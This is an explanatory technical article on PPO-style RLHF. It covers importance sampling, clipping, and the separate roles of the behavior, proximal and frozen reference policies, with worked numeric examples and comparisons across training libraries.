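# Behavior, proximal and reference policies in PPO-style RLHF

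## How PPO-style RLHF updates a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its own answers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the usual pattern with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Human labelers wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labelers then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

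PPO predates its use in RLHF. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO with experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, and its vocabulary comes from those settings.

### Policies, rollouts and advantages

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given state. A language model is a policy. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network with weights $\theta$ gives to that token. Strictly speaking, even a slight change to the weights produces a different policy, so the current policy, meaning the model in training, changes at every gradient step.

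A rollout is one complete answer, which the model samples token by token. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reward is usually a single number for the whole answer, and it need not come from a reward model. A short program can check whether the model gave 77 as the sum of the primes below 20, or whether its code passes a set of unit tests. Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLVR works much like RLHF, with a scoring function in place of the reward model.

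Much of the recent evidence about PPO-style training comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rather than RLHF. The loss is the same. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for instance, uses a PPO-style clipped objective with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Findings about how the loss behaves should therefore mostly carry over to RLHF. Findings that depend on the reward are less safe to carry over, because a learned reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors, which happens much less with a check on arithmetic.

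A raw reward is a poor training signal, since a score of 0.7 may be good for a hard prompt and bad for an easy one. PPO works instead with the advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, an estimate of how much better things turned out than expected. In its classic form PPO trains another network, the value function, to supply the expectation at every token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the PPO variant that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does without that network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Say one answer out of four is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43, so every token of the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token of the others about −0.58. (If all four are right, or all four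 wrong, the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing.)

With advantages in hand, the basic policy gradient is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

an average over the $N$ tokens in the batch. A step along $\hat{g}$ raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage.

The average has to run over text from the current policy, but after a single gradient step the weights have changed and the batch comes from an earlier policy. Generating long answers takes a lot of computation, so discarding the batch after every step would be wasteful. But simply reusing it in the formula above has no good justification, and Schulman and colleagues report that in practice it often produces "destructively large" updates.

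### The importance ratio

Importance sampling is the standard repair. Suppose you want the average of some quantity $f$ under a distribution $p$, but your samples come from another distribution $q$. Multiply and divide by $q(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] = \sum_x p(x) f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\right].$$

The factor $p(x)/q(x)$ is called the importance ratio, or importance weight. The identity is exact if $q$ assigns nonzero probability to everything $p$ can produce.

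Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. The current policy picks A 80% of the time, so its true average reward is 0.8. The data comes from an earlier policy that picked each answer half the time, so the plain average reward in the data is 0.5. Weighting every A by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and every B by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 corrects for this difference. Half the samples then contribute 1.6 and the other half contribute 0, which averages to 0.8, the current policy's true average reward.

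It gives the right answer *on average*, though, and the price for that depends on how far apart the two policies are. Here is the same calculation for four different samplers, with the current policy fixed at 80% for A:

| Sampler's probability of A | Weight on A | Weight on B | Expected estimate | Variance of one weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
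| 0.1 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 5.76 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 63.36 |

In the bottom row, a batch of 100 samples contains one A on average. About 37% of such batches contain no A at all, and the estimate is then 0. A batch with two of them gives 1.6. The estimator is still unbiased and, for a single batch, close to useless, because everything hangs on whether a rare sample with a huge weight turned up. (A sampler that favored A even more than the current policy does would actually lower the variance here, but only because B pays nothing in this example. The weights themselves have zero variance only when the two policies agree.)

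This is worse for language models, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), part of the documentation of an open-source training library, gives an example in which every token's ratio is 1.1. The product is about 2.6 over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100, and reasoning models write answers of many thousands of tokens. When people apply PPO to language models, they use a separate ratio for each token instead of the product. This keeps the numbers manageable but ignores that the preceding tokens also came from the other policy, so it is a decent approximation only while the two policies stay close.

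### What clipping does

PPO's contribution is a cheap way of keeping them close. Write the ratio for one token as

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy from before the update began. The objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\min\left(r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right).$$

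The clip function returns the ratio unchanged if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise returns the nearer bound. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, the bounds are 0.8 and 1.2. If a token had probability 0.30 under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, its ratio stays within these bounds as long as its probability under the current policy is between 0.24 and 0.36.

Suppose the token has a positive advantage and earlier steps have raised its probability to 0.39, a ratio of 1.3. The unclipped term is $1.3\hat{A}_t$ and the clipped term is $1.2\hat{A}_t$, so the minimum is the clipped term. That term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero and the token no longer contributes to the update. If the probability has instead fallen to 0.21, a ratio of 0.7, the minimum is the unclipped term, $0.7\hat{A}_t$, and its gradient still pushes the probability back up.

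For a negative advantage it is the other way round, since multiplying by a negative number reverses which term is smaller. The table gives the value of the objective for a single token:

| | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage +1 | 0.7, gradient raises the probability | 1.0, gradient raises the probability | 1.2, no gradient |
| Advantage −1 | −0.8, no gradient | −1.0, gradient lowers the probability | −1.3, gradient lowers the probability |

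So a token's gradient is zero only when its ratio has left the band in the direction that its advantage favors. Lambert warns against reading too much into the "clip fraction" that many training programs log, because it counts every sample whose ratio is outside the band, including those with a nonzero gradient.

Clipping removes a token's own incentive to move further outside the band, but updates for other tokens can still push its probability ratio well past 1.2 because all tokens share the same weights.

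How much does clipping matter? In the original experiments, a great deal. Schulman and colleagues trained on seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the average was 0.82, and without any limit on the update it was −0.39. (The negative sign comes from one task, a running cheetah, where the unlimited version ended up much worse than random.)

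The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, is the other common measure of how far apart two policies are. The ratio is computed only for the sampled token, while the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over everything $P$ might produce. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters. For the 80/20 and 50/50 policies in the example above, the divergence is 0.193 when $P$ is the 80/20 policy and 0.223 when $P$ is the 50/50 policy (with natural logarithms). Schulman and colleagues also tried penalizing the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ instead of clipping, and the best setting of this penalty scored 0.74 on the robotics tasks. RLHF normally adds a different KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the reference policy, the frozen model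 from which the run started.

### The training loop

PPO alternates between generating text and learning from it. One round goes like this:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the program stores the probability of each sampled token.
2. A reward model or an automatic check scores the answers, and the program turns the scores into advantages.
3. The program splits the batch into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. A full pass over the batch is an epoch, and there may be several.
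4. The updated weights become the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the next round begins.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used batches of 512 answers, minibatches of 64 and a single epoch, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which gives eight gradient steps per round. On the first step, the current policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same model, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. By the eighth, the current policy has been updated seven times since the answers were generated. The setup has not changed much since. For example, nano-verl's documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* (2025) has the same default for $\varepsilon$ and an example that splits a batch of 256 prompts into minibatches of 64.

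The number of steps per batch varies much more. According to Lambert, people often run PPO and GRPO on language models with only one, in which case clipping has no effect. DAPO, a GRPO variant for reasoning models, takes 16. The open Tülu 3 models were trained with four update iterations per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one at 405 billion, to keep training stable.

This probably explains a result that seems to conflict with the robotics scores. *Back to Basics* (2024), which studied RLHF itself, found that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average for every combination of dataset and base model. Turning clipping off did no harm and, if anything, helped slightly. The policy changed so little between rounds that there was hardly anything to clip. The result is good evidence about runs like these, with fresh data and a slowly changing policy, but weak evidence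 about runs that take many steps per batch or learn from text that is several updates old.

$\pi_{\text{old}}$ serves two purposes in PPO. In the pseudocode of Schulman and colleagues, it collects the data, and it is also the denominator of the ratio and the center of the clipping band. Standard PPO uses one name for both because, as Li explains, it assumes that the policy that sampled the tokens is also the policy that anchors the update. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, pointed out that the two purposes are independent, because correcting for where the data came from requires the policy that generated it, while any recent policy can serve as the anchor.

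## The three roles in one training step

A PPO-style loss with a KL penalty compares the current policy, $\pi_\theta$, with three others: the behavior policy, $\mu$, which sampled the tokens; the proximal policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, which anchors the update; and the frozen reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss therefore involves four distributions when the behavior and proximal policies are allowed to differ.

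The behavior policy needs its own symbol partly because most systems run the model in two programs. A rollout engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates text quickly, and a trainer such as FSDP or Megatron computes gradients. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical, and in many systems the engine's weights are also a few updates behind the trainer's.

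### The full loss

With all four distributions in place, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[w_t\,\min\left(r_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right) - \beta\,\hat{D}_t\right],$$

where

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu},\,C\right),\qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}},\qquad \hat{D}_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1.$$

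Each policy symbol here stands for the probability of the sampled token $a_t$ in its context $s_t$. The code minimizes the loss $-J$.

The behavior weight, $w_t$, corrects for the data having been sampled from the behavior policy. The constant $C$ caps this weight so that a few tokens with huge ratios can't dominate the batch. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), the practical guide to this part of the verl training library, gives a default cap of 2. The proximal ratio, $r_t$, is clipped as in standard PPO. The last term penalizes distance from the reference policy using $\hat{D}_t$, a single-token estimate of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The estimate is never negative, and its average over tokens sampled from $\pi_\theta$ is exactly the KL divergence, because the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ averages 1 and cancels the −1.

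NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to another open-source library, presents nearly the same objective, but without the cap. In NeMo RL, the behavior weight is off by default. In TRL, Hugging Face's training library, a correction of this kind is on by default whenever vLLM generates the text, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*.

The behavior weight multiplies only the clipped term, but the tokens in the penalty also come from $\mu$, so $\hat{D}_t$ averages over the wrong distribution. NVIDIA offers a second option that multiplies the KL estimate by the ratio of the current policy to the policy at the start of the step. This removes the error from updates within the step, but not the error from the engine.

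What does each policy do to the gradient? Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights. The other three probabilities are fixed numbers, so the gradient of the ratio is $\nabla_\theta r_t = r_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, a step that *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) writes out for GRPO. A token that the clip leaves alone therefore contributes

$$\left[w_t\,r_t\,\hat{A}_t - \beta\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right)\right]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

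If the weight is below its cap, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ cancels and $w_t r_t$ equals the total ratio, $\pi_\theta/\mu$. The proximal policy then affects a token's gradient only by determining whether the clip sets it to zero.

### The order of events

A step begins with the engine generating answers and logging the probability of every token it draws. The behavior policy $\mu$ has to include everything that affected the draw, including the sampling settings, weights and arithmetic. For example, suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the engine uses top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. If the tokens it keeps, including this one, hold 80% of the probability, the engine draws this token with probability 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so it should log 0.25 rather than 0.20. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) also say in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in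 LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the engine has to report the distribution it drew from.

NVIDIA's library also applies the engine's top-p filter to $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ in the clipped term, so that both policies in each ratio are filtered the same way. The KL penalty uses unfiltered versions of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$, so the loss contains two slightly different versions of the current policy.

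Next, the system scores the answers and computes advantages. Before the first update, the trainer runs the finished answers through the model once and stores its own probability for each token. These stored probabilities are $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, and they stay fixed for every minibatch and epoch on this batch. verl-omni's *Rollout Correction for Diffusion Training (Experimental)* reports that this pass takes about 20% of the time per step for diffusion models, the kind behind most image generators. The share for a language model may be quite different. Some systems save this time by reusing the engine's logged probabilities as $\pi_{\text{prox}}$.

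The frozen model then supplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by computing the probability of each token in the same answers. Throughout the run, it only assigns probabilities to tokens that the engine has already generated. The same is true of the proximal policy if it is separate from the behavior policy.

Finally, for each minibatch, the trainer recomputes $\pi_\theta$ with the latest weights, forms the ratios, and takes a gradient step. The code stores log probabilities, so it computes each ratio as the exponential of a difference, as in the pseudocode for SWIFT, another training library. On the first minibatch all the proximal ratios should be 1, but dropout can change them. It switches off random parts of the network during training, so the same model gives different probabilities for the same text on each pass. PyTorch's documentation for its GRPO loss calls it critical to keep the model in evaluation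 mode, which turns dropout off.

| Policy | When it is set | How long it lasts | What it controls | What breaks if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior, $\mu$ | When the engine draws the token | As long as the trainer uses that token | The correction for who generated the data | The gradient is biased, because the weights correct for the wrong sampler |
| Proximal, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ | Just before the first update on a batch | Every gradient step on that batch | The size of the update | Too old, and the clip blocks useful updates; too close to $\pi_\theta$, and the clip never acts |
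| Reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Before the run | The whole run, unless someone resets it | Drift over the run | The penalty pulls toward the wrong model, or stops limiting total drift |
| Current, $\pi_\theta$ | At every gradient step | One gradient step | The text the next engine update will produce | Ratios change for reasons other than learning, such as dropout |

With InstructGPT's batch settings, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ would last for eight gradient steps and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the whole run. The reference's lifetime is a convention, though. TRL has an option, off by default, that moves the reference toward the current model every 512 steps. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence results for methods that repeatedly reset the KL reference to the most recent policy. It still treats the reference's role as distinct from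 importance weighting and from reusing a batch. A reset changes how long the reference lasts but does not make it the source of the data.

### One token through the loss

Take a token with these probabilities:

- $\mu = 0.20$, from an engine whose weights are a few updates old
- $\pi_{\text{prox}} = 0.25$, from the trainer just before the first update on this batch
- $\pi_\theta = 0.28$, after several minibatches
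- $\pi_{\text{ref}} = 0.10$, from the model at the start of the run

The advantage is +1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the cap is 2. The behavior weight is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 and the proximal ratio is 0.28/0.25 = 1.12. The proximal ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, so the token contributes 1.25 × 1.12 = 1.40 to the objective, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is multiplied by the same 1.40.

Now suppose the program keeps just one "old policy" and fills both roles with it. It can do this in two ways, and they fail differently:

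| Treatment | Weight | Ratio in the clip | Factor on the gradient | Log ratio to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.40 | 1.03 |
| $\mu$ serves as the anchor too | 1 | 1.40 | 0 | 1.03 |
| $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ stands in for the sampler | 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.03 |

With $\mu$ as the anchor, the band covers probabilities from 0.16 to 0.24. Updates on earlier batches had already raised the token's probability to 0.25, so clipping removes its gradient from the start of training on this batch.

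The clip's effect depends on the sign of the advantage. With an advantage of −1, separate policies and anchoring at $\mu$ both give a factor of −1.40, because the clip doesn't stop a push back toward the anchor. So when a token's probability has risen well above its value under $\mu$, the clip blocks updates that would raise it further but allows those that would lower it. In video-game experiments, Hilton and colleagues found that anchoring at the behavior policy held back learning unnecessarily when the data was slightly stale, but that the extra stability helped when it was very stale.

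Using $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ in place of the sampler causes the opposite problem. The clip works as intended, but the factor is 1.12 when it should be 1.40, a fifth too small. A higher learning rate wouldn't fix this, because the error varies from token to token. If $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ had been 0.10 instead of 0.25, the correct weight would have been 0.5, and a weight of 1 would have been twice as large as it should be. Tokens that have become more likely since sampling get too little weight, and tokens that have become less likely get too much.

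Both of Li's verl documents call this second mistake common in reinforcement learning for language models. An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much damage it can do in a severe case. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with an automatically checked reward. The engine kept its initial weights for all 40 training steps. They measured the KL divergence between each trained model and one trained on fresh data, then divided it by the divergence between two independent runs on fresh data.

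When PPO used the trainer's latest weights as its anchor and had no behavior weight, the divergence between trainer and engine reached 699 times this noise floor. Test accuracy fell from 8.2% before training to 0%, while training on fresh data gave 46.5%. The clip gave no protection, since the divergence was 534 times the floor without it. The clip limited movement within each batch, but its ratio did not measure the growing distance between trainer and engine.

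The missing weight seems to be the main problem. A policy gradient without any correction reached 345 times the floor. Weighting each token by the total ratio, capped at 2, reduced this to 4.5 times, with an accuracy of 20.9%. Li and colleagues' method, which anchors the clip at the engine's weights, stayed at 1.9 times the floor and reached 31.7% accuracy. It also corrects for engine numerics and can refresh the engine's weights, so the gap between 699 and 1.9 doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor. An engine that never updates is also an extreme case, and the usual error from a slightly stale engine should be much smaller.

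The log ratio to the reference, $\log(0.28/0.10) \approx 1.03$, is the same in every row of the table because it doesn't depend on $\mu$ or $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. It gives $\hat{D}_t \approx 0.39$. With $\beta = 0.04$, the penalty subtracts 0.04 × (1 − 0.10/0.28) ≈ 0.026 from the factor on the gradient, which falls from 1.40 to about 1.37. At $\beta = 0.001$, the value that Hugging Face gives for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the effect is forty times smaller. But if the clip has removed the first term, only the penalty remains, and it lowers the token's probability even though its advantage is positive.

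### When policies drop out

Several familiar algorithms are special cases of the full objective. If $\varepsilon$ is infinite, clipping has no effect and the two ratios multiply to $\pi_\theta/\mu$. The loss then no longer depends on the proximal policy, which leaves an ordinary importance-weighted policy gradient. Hilton and colleagues use this reduction as a sanity check on their version of the loss.

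For tokens whose weight exceeds the cap, the choice of anchor affects the size of the gradient even without clipping. Suppose $\mu$ in the example were 0.10. The uncapped weight would be 2.5 and the total ratio 2.8, but with a cap of 2 the product is 2 × 1.12 = 2.24. If the anchor were at 0.28 instead of 0.25, the product would be 2.

Setting $\beta = 0$ removes the reference policy. This is the default in TRL, which then saves memory by not loading a reference model. Clipping still applies, so a run without a KL penalty can still have a proximal policy, but this doesn't mean that anything limits the policy's total drift.

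If $\pi_{\text{prox}} = \mu$, the behavior weight is 1 and the clipped term is that of standard PPO. The two policies can be equal because the engine has fresh weights and matches the trainer's numerics, or because the programmer used the engine's logged probabilities as the anchor, which Li calls "bypass mode". The clipped ratio is then $\pi_\theta/\mu$, which already corrects for the sampler. Li warns that multiplying by another importance weight would apply that correction twice. For the example token with an advantage of −1, a second factor of 1.40 would change the term from −1.40 to −1.96.

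In the simplest case, the trainer makes one update per fresh batch, and the engine and trainer have identical numerics. Then $\mu$, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are equal when the trainer computes the gradient, so the behavior weight, the proximal ratio and the total ratio are all 1, and clipping has no effect. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses this case to remove the minimum and the clip from the GRPO objective before differentiating it.

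A ratio of 1 doesn't mean a gradient of zero. TRL's formula for the case divides $\pi_\theta$ by a copy of itself and tells the software to treat the copy as a constant. The value is always 1, but the gradient is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so with $\beta = 0$ the whole objective has the same gradient as the basic policy gradient. (The ratio to the reference policy is usually not 1, except at the very start of the run.)

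Getting identical numerics from the engine and the trainer is the hard part. If they disagree slightly, one update per fresh batch still gives a proximal ratio of 1, but the behavior weight varies from token to token. The absence of clipping is therefore not evidence that the data came from the current policy.

### Two meanings of "reference policy"

Many documents use "reference policy" for the clipping anchor. Li describes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in verl as the reference policy for PPO clipping. Li and colleagues' section on the "reference policy of PPO" is also about the anchor, not a frozen starting model. In *PROMA*, Abrahamsen (2026) presents a "reference-free" method and describes PPO as limiting deviations from "a reference policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$". "Reference-free" here means that the method needs no clipping anchor, but a reader who takes the reference policy to be the starting model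 would expect the method to drop the KL penalty toward that model.

Hugging Face's page has both meanings of "reference policy" next to one formula. The formula has $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ in the clipped ratio and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the KL term. The explanation below it says that clipping keeps updates from deviating too far from the reference policy. This is wrong if the reference policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because clipping limits only how far the model moves in each batch, and small changes over hundreds of batches can still take it far from where it started.

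The phrase "three policies" is also ambiguous. *From Two Policies to Three* (Wang and Zhang, 2025) uses it for the behavior policy, the "reference policy" and the target policy. Its reference policy is the clipping anchor and its target policy is the current policy, so the frozen model isn't one of the three. The paper bounds how far an objective computed on data from $\mu$ can be from the true reward of $\pi_\theta$. The bound is a constant times the sum of two gaps, one between $\mu$ and the anchor and one between the anchor and $\pi_\theta$. The frozen model isn't in that sum because it neither generated the data nor limits the current update.

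The names translate as follows:

| Document | Behavior policy | Proximal policy | Frozen reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, for verl | $\pi_{\text{rollout}}$ | $\pi_{\text{old}}$, "reference policy for PPO clipping" | Not one of the three |
| Wang and Zhang | $\mu$ | $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, "reference policy" | Not one of the three |
| NVIDIA | $\pi_{\text{inference}}$ | $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
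| Hugging Face | $\pi^{\text{inference}}$ | $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, once "the reference policy" | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |

"Old policy" is also ambiguous. In verl's decoupled mode, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ comes from the trainer's weights just before the updates begin. In *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026), $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is what the trainer's software would compute with the weights that the engine used. The two agree if the engine is up to date. If it is several updates behind, they are different policies, and the trainer may no longer have the weights it needs to compute the second one. In SWIFT's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, the rule for discarding badly mismatched answers uses $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to mean the engine's logged probabilities if they exist and the trainer's otherwise.

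The symbols are also confusing. In TRL's documentation, $\mu$ is the number of updates per batch. In the KL version of PPO, $\beta$ multiplies a penalty toward the old policy, while in GRPO it normally multiplies the penalty toward the frozen reference. PyTorch's GRPO loss reports the KL divergences to the reference and inference policies separately, which avoids confusing the two.

A KL term doesn't guarantee a frozen reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its method with GRPO in small experiments that train models from scratch, so there is no starting model worth staying near. Its GRPO baseline uses a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.04$ toward the policy that generated the current batch. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward came at the end of an episode. According to the paper, the penalty helps because it keeps the policy close to the data during repeated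 updates on one batch, which is the proximal policy's role. The formula looks the same as the usual penalty toward a reference model, so the two can be told apart only by how long the policy in the penalty stays fixed.

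## Separating the proximal policy from the behavior policy

PPO's clipped formula hides the two roles of $\pi_{\text{old}}$, because the symbol appears in it only once. Hilton and colleagues therefore start from PPO's other version, which has a KL penalty and a separate term for each role:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\hat{A}_t - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right].$$

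(The coefficient is $\lambda$ here because $\beta$ already stands for the weight on the penalty toward the frozen reference policy.)

The first $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the denominator of an importance ratio. It has to be the policy that drew the action, or the gradient is biased, so it becomes $\mu$. The second is a target that the penalty pulls the current policy toward. A target doesn't need to have generated any data. It only needs to be recent, so it becomes $\pi_{\text{prox}}$:

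$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}_{\text{decoupled}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\hat{A}_t - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{prox}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right].$$

The clipped version takes one more step. Probabilities are positive, so $1/\pi_{\text{old}}$ can move outside the minimum:

$$\min\left(r_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_t\right) = \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\min\left(\pi_\theta\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}\big(\pi_\theta,(1-\varepsilon)\pi_{\text{old}},(1+\varepsilon)\pi_{\text{old}}\big)\hat{A}_t\right).$$

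Now $\pi_{\text{old}}$ appears three times. The copy in front weights the sample, so it becomes $\mu$. The two copies inside the clip set the edges of the band, so they become $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ then gives

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\min\left(r_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_t\right),\qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

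This is the clipped term of the full loss, without the cap on the behavior weight. The factoring is exact, but which copy becomes which policy is a design choice, justified partly by experiments.

### Training on stale data

Hilton and colleagues tested the choice on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games. They collected data in rounds of 65,536 game steps, but held each batch in a buffer and trained on it a fixed number of rounds later. Asynchronous training causes similar delays. They compared three versions of PPO, where "recent" means the policy just before the current round of updates:

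| Policy in the importance ratio | Anchor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recent | Recent | Highly unstable with even a little staleness |
| Behavior | Behavior | Learning held back at low staleness, but extra stability on very stale data |
| Behavior | Recent | Little loss up to about 8 rounds of staleness |

The comparison separates the two errors well. The unstable version has the same anchor as the decoupled one, so its instability comes from the wrong importance weights. The version that anchors at the behavior policy has correct weights, so the old anchor limits its performance.

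Eight rounds is more than 500,000 game steps and, with the default three epochs and eight minibatches, 192 gradient steps. Neither number should carry over directly to language models, because the important quantity is presumably how far the policy moves in that time, which depends on the learning rate, the network and the task. The reward here is also a game score rather than a model of human preferences.

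The old anchor probably helps when the data is very stale because the clip then limits the total ratio. Raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage stops improving the objective once that probability is 20% above its value when the data was collected. In the decoupled version, the anchor moves with the policy. If an action's probability rises by 20% in each of eight rounds, its behavior weight is $1.2^8 \approx 4.3$, and the clip allows a further 20%. The only other limit in these runs kept the total ratio below 100, for numerical stability, so a few large weights could dominate a batch.

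### Earlier and parallel versions

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, had already partly separated the two policies. It maximizes an importance-weighted objective while keeping the average KL divergence from the previous policy below a limit. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) writes the distribution that samples actions as a separate $q$. On Atari games, $q$ could be uniform over the possible actions while the constraint stayed centered on the previous policy. The states, however, still came from the previous policy.

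The theory of mirror descent gives a cleaner reason for having an anchor. Mirror descent is a general optimization method in which each step maximizes an approximation of the objective minus a penalty on the distance from the last iterate. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, showed that TRPO approximates this method, with an exact update of the form

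$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(\eta\,A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size and $A^{\pi_k}$ is the advantage under $\pi_k$. The derivation assumes a fully known environment, so it involves no sampling at all. The anchor $\pi_k$ is in the formula because it is the last iterate. Hilton and colleagues credit this view with making it clear that decoupling is possible.

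They also cite the similar objective in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (Tomar, Shani and colleagues, 2020) as concurrent work. That method trains on states from a replay buffer, a store of old experience, with a KL penalty toward a recent copy of the policy. It doesn't need a behavior weight, because it draws new actions from the current policy and scores them with a learned value function.

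The proximal policy must be an older copy of the current policy for the KL penalty to have any effect. When the two policies are equal, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. The first step after the copy is refreshed is therefore an ordinary policy gradient step. Tomar and colleagues refreshed the copy every $m$ gradient steps, and $m = 1000$ gave the most reasonable results across their robotics tasks.

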